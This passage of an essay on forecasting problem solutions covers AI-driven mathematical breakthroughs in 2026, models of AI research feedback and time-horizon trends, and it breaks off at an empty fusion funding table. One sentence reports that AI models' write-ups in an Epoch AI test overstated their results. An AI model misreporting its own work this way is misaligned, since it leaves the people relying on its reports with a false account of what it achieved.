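Having more mathematicians doesn't necessarily raise the hazard rate of each conjecture, because they also pose more conjectures. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of new conjectures grew at about the same rate as the world's population. If mathematicians spread themselves evenly over the open problems, the number working on each would stay the same. But a famous problem probably attracts more people over time, so its rate could still rise.

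The data showed some sign of a rising rate. The total number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year and the number of conjectures by only 2%. But solutions also grow faster at first, when a list is young and few of its conjectures have had time to be solved, so this isn't strong evidence. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the process was too non-stationary, and the data too few, for a meaningful answer, and they offered 41% only as a best guess.

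### Thirty-two problems in six months

The change in 2026 was far larger than anything these studies had considered. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a run of results by AI systems and by mathematicians working with them. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

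At Hisano and Sornette's rate, a list of 100 problems should yield 0.5 solutions in six months, and at Bergal's rate 0.3. These samples aren't strictly comparable with djbinder's. The two older studies used named conjectures on Wikipedia, some of them centuries old, while djbinder's ranking by mentions favours problems in active fields. The wave of solutions also prompted djbinder's count, so the six months weren't a random period.

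Lists can also differ in what they count as one problem. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by how important AI models judge them to be, sometimes lists a special case or a generalisation separately, so one proof can remove several entries. For example, Levent Alpöge's proof in November covered both the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

Recorded solution dates can also be wrong. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had noticed. For those problems, the date of the status change is later than the date of the solution.

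None of this comes close to explaining the difference. The fairest comparison is with djbinder's own figures for earlier years, which show fewer than 32 solutions between 1992 and 2025, or less than one a year. That is close to the one a year expected from 100 problems at the 1% rate. The pace in 2026 was therefore at least 68 times the earlier average. At 2% growth a year, the number of mathematicians would take more than two centuries to rise 68-fold.

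### How many attempts failed

Looking only at solved problems can mislead us about AI, as it can with Arbesman and Courtland's list of 18. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, we can't tell whether it solved ten problems out of twelve attempted or ten out of a thousand.

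OpenAI's release of 6 October was more informative because it included the number of problems attempted. A model had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

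The 6% and djbinder's 32% measure different things. A typical result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. The 100 most-discussed problems had the attention of several companies and many mathematicians for six months. Some also received more computation. OpenAI said, for instance, that its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure. The extra effort could explain why famous problems were solved more often, even though they were probably harder.

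Only 21% of the 372 AI results were counterexamples, and djbinder found a similar share, a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems. The share among human results over the past decade was a quarter. The low AI share matters for forecasts because if AI mostly found counterexamples, which a computer can search for and check easily, true conjectures would be about as likely to stay open as before.

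The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. At the start of that year, Hisano and Sornette's rate implied a 1% chance that it would be solved by the end of the year, and both Bergal's rate and Gott's rule implied about 0.6%. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, the day before the release, someone at dinner asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

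### What 2026 means for each model

A constant hazard rate of 1% a year implies about one solution a year on a list of 100 problems, so one solution would not refute it, but thirty-two in six months does. The rate had never been constant in the way the model requires, because it depended on who was doing mathematics and with what tools. These had changed slowly enough for a constant to look adequate. The averaging view, applied to the number of famous problems solved each year, fails for the same reason, because the average itself changed, even though yearly counts had varied little around the old one.

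The missing-ideas model can fit the jump if researchers and AI systems began to find ideas much faster. It also explains why some problems would stay open. If the new rate gives a problem that lacks one idea a 32% chance of being solved within six months, a problem that lacks three ideas has only a 0.7% chance, because all three must be found in that time. A forecaster could therefore believe that AI has transformed mathematics and still expect P versus NP to stay open for some years.

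The interacting-factors view did better, since Jones's model had predicted large gains for mathematics. But the model could estimate the size of those gains only after the forecaster guessed how many tasks AI would take over.

If difficulty is unknown across orders of magnitude, whether the model can explain the jump depends on how much AI added to the total effort. Under the log-uniform prior, solving 32% of the open problems requires total effort to rise 4.4-fold if the greatest plausible difficulty is 100 times the effort so far, 9-fold if it is 1,000 times, and 83-fold if it is a million times. All of these increases are conceivable, and nobody has measured how many mathematician-years the AI systems' work was worth, so the model's fit is weak evidence for it. The view that results get harder while effort grows explains the jump in the same way, and implies that the pace will fall back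 unless effort keeps growing.

P versus NP is still open. That isn't surprising even at the pace of 2026, because 68 of djbinder's 100 problems were also still unsolved after the six months. Those 68 are probably harder for AI than the ones that were solved, so the solution rate in those months may overstate the hazard rate for problems that are still open.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

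On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Eight days later Fortnow repeated an old prediction that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Both are experts on this problem, and both believe that P does not equal NP.

A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no fast method exists, a kind of result computer scientists call a lower bound. Aaronson is optimistic because AI systems proved three lower bounds in the week before he wrote. One was OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot go below 9/4, and another was its similar result for the Fourier transform. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. If the two were similarly hard, the proof of one is good evidence that the other is within reach. But he may have overestimated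 the difficulty of the matrix multiplication bound.

The third, VP ≠ VNP, is closer to P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes it as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that computer scientists have considered a warm-up since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from an n × n table, the determinant and the permanent. A circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. The conjecture was that no such circuit can compute the permanent within such a limit.

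Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November. Anthropic's bound, which is the stronger, is roughly

n^((ln n)^(1/3))

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent keeps growing with n, so no fixed power is enough. It grows very slowly, however. Ignoring the constant, it is about 2.4 when n is a million and 3 when n is a trillion, while the best known circuits need about 2^n steps. To prove P ≠ NP, a bound that grows this slowly would be enough, but it would have to hold for every possible program, not just those that add and multiply.

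Fortnow is pessimistic because of that difference. Somebody would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network of practical size with any weights, and researchers can't yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He sees no good approach to the problem, and compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the Moon.

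Computer scientists have also proved that some approaches can't work. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives an example that uses "oracles", imaginary devices that answer certain questions in a single step. With some oracles P equals NP, and with others it doesn't, so an argument that would still hold if every program had the same oracle can't settle whether P equals NP. This rules out a large family of proofs, but Gasarch notes that researchers really want to know whether all known techniques together are insufficient, and nobody has shown that.

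A month before his forecast, Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined old ideas, but *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a different kind of result, about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, mathematicians used a network of 1,581 points to show that this takes at least five colours. OpenAI raised the minimum to six using a new, weaker version of an existing notion of "measurable" colouring, although Gasarch had assumed that it searched for a larger network. He calls the proof a clear case in which search had reached its limits and AI found another approach.

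The Unique Games Conjecture is a second example. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she called the paper horribly written but said its central step uses a completely new code, or way of encoding information. That seems to be the kind of invention Fortnow doubts AI can make, although P versus NP may need much more of it.

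Experts' records give little reason to trust either forecast. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs, and he now admits he failed to imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs themselves. Gasarch, who writes the blog with him, predicted in 2006 that someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In 2016 he predicted a proof by 2026, which turned out to be right, but in January 2026 he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years. The conjecture was proved less than a year later. He had predicted a longer wait each time, much as Gott's rule implies for a problem that stays open.

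Both experts could also be wrong about the answer. In October AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that many researchers had relied on. Their algorithm is far too slow to show that P equals NP, but it means a central problem in NP is easier than most experts had assumed.

A reader of Fortnow's December post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. Anyone confident that AI will fail would then have to be confident that people would fail for centuries. The reader cited the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, which must once have looked hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement.

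The strength of this argument depends on the model. Suppose AI adds the equivalent of 300 years of work to the 55 that researchers have already spent on P versus NP. If each year of work has a constant 1% chance of producing a solution, the added work has a 95% chance of solving the problem. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance is 40% if the greatest plausible difficulty is 100 times the effort so far, and 13% if it is a million times that effort.

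## Does AI research labour raise the rate for good or only once?

Adding a fixed amount of AI work to a problem, like the hypothetical 300 years on P versus NP, brings a solution forward once. But research can also improve the AI systems that do the research, which could keep raising the rate. In models of this feedback loop, progress can accelerate for a long time. In a rival account, each generation of AI quickly finds what it can and then stalls until a better one arrives.

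### When feedback accelerates

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a simple example of feedback. An economy with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its input grows by 1% per period. When input reaches 400 units, growth is still 1% if output has doubled to 40, but it is 2% if output has risen to 80 and 0.75% if output has risen only to 30.

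Forethought uses r for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. In the three cases r is 1, 2 and about 0.6, and growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. For AI software, the input is research effort and the output is better software, so r is the ratio λ/β from the equation for the growth of knowledge. While people do the research, the number of researchers can grow regardless of r. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort grows only as fast as the software improves, so r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

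Estimates of r from past software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. After adjusting for other factors, such as the limited computing power available for experiments, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) settles on a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In this model, each doubling of software quality multiplies the time needed for the next one by

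2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how well research can be split among more workers. If p is ½, each doubling takes 6% less time than the last when r is 1.2, 22% less when r is 3.6, and 68% more when r is 0.4.

The model starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought's median guess is that this immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. Software had been doubling in efficiency about every three months, so the first doubling would take 11 days. Matching three years of AI progress at the old pace through software alone would take 24 doublings, because software had accounted for about half of that progress. At a constant 11 days each, these would take nine months, so the initial jump in speed matters a great deal even if progress never accelerates afterwards. If p is ½, they would take five months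 when r is 1.2 and 29 months when r is 0.8.

These figures do not account for the limits of software. Forethought assumes that software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient, and that r falls to zero as software approaches its limit. When Forethought varies all the inputs, its model gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and a 20% chance of at least ten. Forethought warns that the inputs involve a lot of guesswork.

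### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an optimisation problem to an apple tree. Each apple is an improvement that someone could find. People can reach the whole tree, while AI agents pick faster but can reach only the lower part. The share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

In this equation, λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach. Spending on people and agents is x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term gives the low apples that remain, which both can pick, and the second gives the high ones, which only people can pick. (These rates have nothing to do with Forethought's r.)

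Suppose that agents can reach half of the apples, and that a dollar spent on agents finds apples within their reach ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. If spending is in millions of dollars, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1, the share of apples picked is:

| Total spending | Only people | Only agents | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| $2.2 million | 20% | 44% | 44% |
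| $5 million | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| $10 million | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| $20 million | 86% | 50% | 91% |

Agents start faster, but people overtake them after about $7 million. The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar would find as much if spent on people, which happens when x_A reaches

(1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H))

In the example, this is ln 9, or $2.2 million. With another $2.2 million, agents would find only 5% of the apples, while people would find 11% with the same sum.

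People would have needed $5.9 million to get as far as the agents did with $2.2 million, so the agents have moved a field that spends $1 million a year on people almost six years ahead. If the field then goes back to that spending, people find about 10% of the remaining apples each year, the same rate as before.

A better generation of agents produces another jump. If it can reach half of the high apples, it can pick until only about a quarter of all the apples are left on the tree, which puts the field another eight years ahead. If a new generation arrived every year, the jumps would look like a lasting increase in the rate for as long as each generation reached much higher than the one before. This is one reason Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth.

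They also consider agents who pick apples that make the next generation taller. Suppose that extending the agents' reach by one percentage point lets them find improvements that extend the next generation's reach by 0.8 points. The improvements that generation finds add 0.64 points, and so on, until the total gain levels off at 5 points. If each point leads to another 1.2 instead, the gains keep growing. Whether the gains level off or keep growing therefore depends on how densely the improvements lie just above the agents' current reach.

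This resembles Forethought's condition that r must exceed 1. But Forethought describes software with a single number, its efficiency, so a thousand small adjustments can be worth as much as a new idea. In the apple-picking model, small adjustments and new ideas aren't interchangeable, because agents that have made all the small adjustments still can't reach the new idea.

### What agents can reach

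Cunningham and Shetty's examples from early 2026 fit their model well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. It found about 20 that together cut training time by around 11%. In the nanoGPT speedrun, human entrants had cut the time by 21% with a new optimiser, while two contributions by AI systems saved about 1% each. From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent contributes between a week and a month of professional work to an optimisation problem, though running the agent again would not add the same amount.

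Epoch AI tested a harder kind of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. The test covered only one method, but a self-sustaining loop would probably need inventions of this kind.

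Results in mathematics suggest the opposite. OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication came from a new approach, not from small adjustments to the laser method. In April, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's description of AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but by November that description was out of date. The apple-picking model can explain this as a large increase in reach, but that explanation gives forecasters little reason to expect the next increase to be small.

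### Vulnerabilities, mathematics and optimisation

If AI raises the rate of discovery, public records should show it. METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes in slope around the start of that year. The clearest were in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
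|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Both kinds of model are compatible with this surge. Old programs contain years of accumulated flaws, and a new generation of AI may be working through the ones it can find. If so, the count should fall until a better AI arrives, but seven months of data are too few to show whether it will. The surge may also overstate the growth in important flaws. In the first half of 2026, disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but those that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

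The survey found a smaller acceleration in mathematics, which was harder to measure. Mathematicians posted about twice as many combinatorics papers in July as in January, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. The survey also came before most of the year's famous proofs.

A survey of seven long-running records in optimisation found no clear acceleration. An AI system had cut the record time in an image-recognition speed contest by 23%, but people had made comparable improvements before. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became 13% faster in its 2022 release and only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, improved sharply two months after the survey.

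This result matters for feedback models because much of AI research is optimisation. If AI agents greatly sped up such work, records like these should improve faster. But the survey covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models. People may also have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities with AI than on making Gurobi faster.

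### Evidence from inside the companies

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was an index of benchmark scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

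METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

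A year at twice the old pace is good evidence that the rate has risen, but not that it will stay high or keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from public models alone. He thinks that explanation fails once unreleased models are included. Several jumps in quick succession could still produce the same data, as in the apple-picking model with frequent releases. Mowshowitz also points out that many forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

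OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so if they gave the agents harder ones as the agents improved, the true gain was larger.

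### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR's time horizons have grown much faster than this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's 46% suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours on its own research tasks, about a ninth as long.

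METR also tested tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study remains this difficult for AI, it could be one of the bottlenecks in Jones's model.

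Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and that the gap was growing. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by only about 18 months at METR's pace. A growing gap is a bigger problem because it means horizons on real work double more slowly. But if some internal tasks are impossible or badly specified, agents can't reach 80% success no matter how capable they become. A 50% threshold is less sensitive to this.

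The test results have weaknesses too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster for a while, but the best models had passed that range by March 2025, when their horizon was about an hour.

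*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move a forecast date by a little over four months.

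### How the shape of the curve moves a date

A forecaster also has to decide whether the doubling time will stay constant. Suppose the target is a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Starting from 27 hours, this takes log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2 doublings. At a constant 3.6 months each, they take 22 months. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

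T(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9), the wait is 17 months from November 2026, which puts the target date in April 2028. If each takes 10% more (q = 1.1), the wait is 29 months and the target date is April 2029.

The difference grows with the number of doublings. It was much larger in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of its best engineer far faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median requirement was a horizon of 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, and Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Without their other adjustments,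 the three curves give these waits:

| Start and target | Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Constant | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours to 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

Lifland gave the accelerating curve a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave the slowing curve 10%.

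### The dispute over *AI 2027*

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal checked the forecast's code in 2025 and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, and it passes any finite target before then. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date in the simulation was still 2026.

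Lifland and Jurkovic argued, mainly on conceptual grounds, that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. Titotal doubted this, especially for AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The historical data had only 11 points, too few to settle the matter. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

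The curve isn't absurd as an approximation over a limited period. Its defenders argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon should become infinite at some point. But this doesn't show that the acceleration had already begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

Early results could not distinguish constant from accelerating growth either. Starting from 15 minutes, the constant and accelerating curves both give about 32 minutes after five months, and they differ by only about 20% after a year. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter took this as strong evidence against acceleration. The commenter was using a published graph that showed about four hours by the end of 2025, but Lifland had already agreed with titotal that this graph did not represent the forecast's simulations.

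By November 2026 the curves had separated further. Starting from one hour at 50% success in March 2025, the constant curve gives 22 hours after 20 months and the accelerating one gives 48. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to the constant curve but within a factor of 2.3 of both, so measurement error alone could explain either difference.

Titotal also criticised Lifland and Jurkovic for applying a growing speed-up from AI's help with research to all three curves, which made even the "constant" one accelerate. Applied to past years, their formula implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The authors later acknowledged an error in the speed-up code that had made one of their median dates about nine months too early.

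AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) changed this part of the group's earlier forecast most. The earlier forecast had implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research work, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The new model includes diminishing returns, so a constant boost to research speeds up progress less and less over time. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from the smaller effect of AI's help with research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, counting the computation that experiments need added about another, and other revised estimates made up the rest.

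The new model keeps the accelerating curve for time horizons, but its treatment of feedback is more cautious. It separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. In the median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings got faster.

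Evidence since then has mostly pointed towards faster progress. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote both forecasts, had earlier assumed a constant doubling time in the new model, which delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, close to METR's latest estimate, the model gave 2030.

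## One record, different models, different dates

Forecasters can agree on every fact about a problem and still predict solution dates decades apart. Suppose researchers have worked on a problem for 40 years, and their yearly effort has doubled every 20 years. Eight advances have raised its progress measure from 0 to 40, and the problem would be solved at 100.

| Model | Calculation | Further wait | Chance of a solution within 20 years |
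|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60 points at 1 point a year | 60 years | under 1% |
| Progress proportional to cumulative effort | 4.5 more units of effort | 22 years | 38% |
| Constant hazard rate of 1% a year | ln 2 / 0.01 | 69 years | 18% |
| Laplace's rule | 40 + 1 | 41 years | 33% |
| Log-uniform difficulty, up to 100 times the effort so far | total effort must rise tenfold | 59 years | 18% |
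| Two of five necessary ideas still missing | 1.68 / (3/40) | 22 years | 44% |

For the second row, the effort of the first 20 years counts as one unit. Researchers put in two more units over the following 20, so three units produced 40 points. At that rate, the remaining 60 points should need 4.5 units. Researchers will put in four units over the coming 20 years, and the last half-unit will take less than two years more.

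The next three rows don't use the score. The last row assumes that only three of the eight advances were necessary ideas, which gives a rate of 3/40 a year. It has the same median as the effort model, but for unrelated reasons.

The chances in the first two rows assume that advances arrive at random and are worth five points each, so researchers need twelve more. Eight advances are too few to measure the pace well. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, the estimated pace has a relative error of 50%. That error widens the steady forecast to between 40 and 120 years, but it widens the effort forecast only to between 16 and 34 years, because growing effort soon makes up for a low yield.

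### When effort changes

The forecasts respond very differently to a change in effort. The table below adds a model in which results get harder as effort grows. In that model, each doubling of cumulative effort, including work the field did before anyone posed the problem, adds 20 points.

| Model | Yearly effort keeps doubling every 20 years | Yearly effort stays level | Yearly effort rises tenfold at once, then keeps doubling |
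|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60 years | 60 years | 60 years |
| Proportional to cumulative effort | 22 years | 32 years | 3 years |
| 20 points per doubling of cumulative effort | 60 years | 202 years | 15 years |

If AI multiplies effort tenfold, the forecast is therefore 3, 15 or 60 years. The forecast also depends on what AI can do. If AI can gain only half of the remaining 60 points, people have to gain the other 30. That takes about 30 years at the old average of one point a year, or 13 if their progress is proportional to their own growing effort.

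### Averaging the models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can average their probabilities. Suppose the missing-ideas model gets half the weight, and the constant hazard rate and Laplace's rule get a quarter each. The chance of a solution within 20 years is then 35%, and the median wait is 30 years. Averaging the three medians instead would give 39 years.

| Years from now | Still open: constant rate | Still open: Laplace's rule | Still open: two missing ideas | Still open: weighted average |
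|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| 50 | 61% | 45% | 11% | 32% |
| 100 | 37% | 29% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 200 | 14% | 17% | almost 0% | 8% |

The averaged forecast has a long tail because the slowest models account for nearly all of the late dates. The missing-ideas model gives a 90% chance of a solution within 52 years, but the averaged forecast takes 162 years to reach 90%. If the problem is still open after a century, the weight on the missing-ideas model should fall from 50% to about 1%. The mean wait under Laplace's rule is infinite, so the mean wait under the averaged forecast is infinite too, however little weight the rule gets.

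The same thing happened when Epoch AI combined five models of when AI would become general or transformative. The model with half the weight had a median of 2052. The weighted average had a median of 2089, with a 10% chance that such AI would arrive after 3022.

Epoch AI warns that such results depend on the weights, and even more on the method of averaging. For forecasts based on judgement, it took the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. In the invented example, that would lower the chance that the problem is still open after 100 years from 17% to 5%, because one model gives that outcome a very low probability, which has more influence on a geometric mean. Averaging the probabilities is right for a forecaster who believes that one of the models is correct but doesn't know which.

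### Observations that separate the models

The past record can help set the weights. Halfway through the 40 years, the score should have been 20 if progress was steady and 13 if it was proportional to cumulative effort. This is a weak test because there were only eight advances. If four of them came in the first 20 years, the record favours steady progress by a factor of 1.6. If three did, it favours the effort model by a factor of 1.25.

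Waiting gives a stronger test because the gap between the predictions widens. Over the next 20 years, steady progress implies about four more advances and the effort model implies about eleven.

Later data can also change how a trend looks. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of steamships crossing the Atlantic. When aircraft first made the crossing, nobody could tell whether the ships' times had been improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster at the time would probably have taken the trend to be exponential and expected a much shorter wait.

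More years of data won't show whether progress is steady or comes at 20 points per doubling of effort unless the growth of effort changes. If effort levelled off, the doubling model would predict 15 points over the next 20 years instead of 20, and the gap between the two models' predictions would keep growing.

The forecast also depends on which parts of the problem have progressed. Suppose the score is the sum of ten components worth ten points each, and the total has reached 40 after 40 years of work on all ten. If every component stands at 4 and keeps its pace, all of them will be finished in another 60 years. But if researchers have finished four components and made no progress on the other six, Laplace's rule gives a median wait of 41 years for each of the six. If the six are independent, the median wait for the last of them is about 335 years.

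### Fusion power

Fusion power has a well-documented measure of progress and a long list of missed dates. A fusion reactor has to keep its fuel hot and dense long enough for atomic nuclei to join and release energy. Physicists multiply the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat, and call the result the triple product.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the published results. In tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, the record rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling every 20 months. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected tokamaks to reach the level planned for ITER, an international reactor now under construction in France, by about 2000. According to ITER (2024), the reactor will start running in 2039 on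 deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs to reach that level. That start was previously scheduled for 2035.

The trend stopped because nobody built the next machine. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recounts that Congress cut the American fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, and that the record-holding tokamak closed in 1997. ITER's partners could not agree to start construction during the 1990s. Korzekwa makes a similar point about the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked very badly. Anyone forecasting its successor would have asked when someone would fund another expedition, rather than extrapolated from the data.

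American planners had allowed for this. In ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the government's energy research agency gave a different date for each of five levels of funding:

| Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
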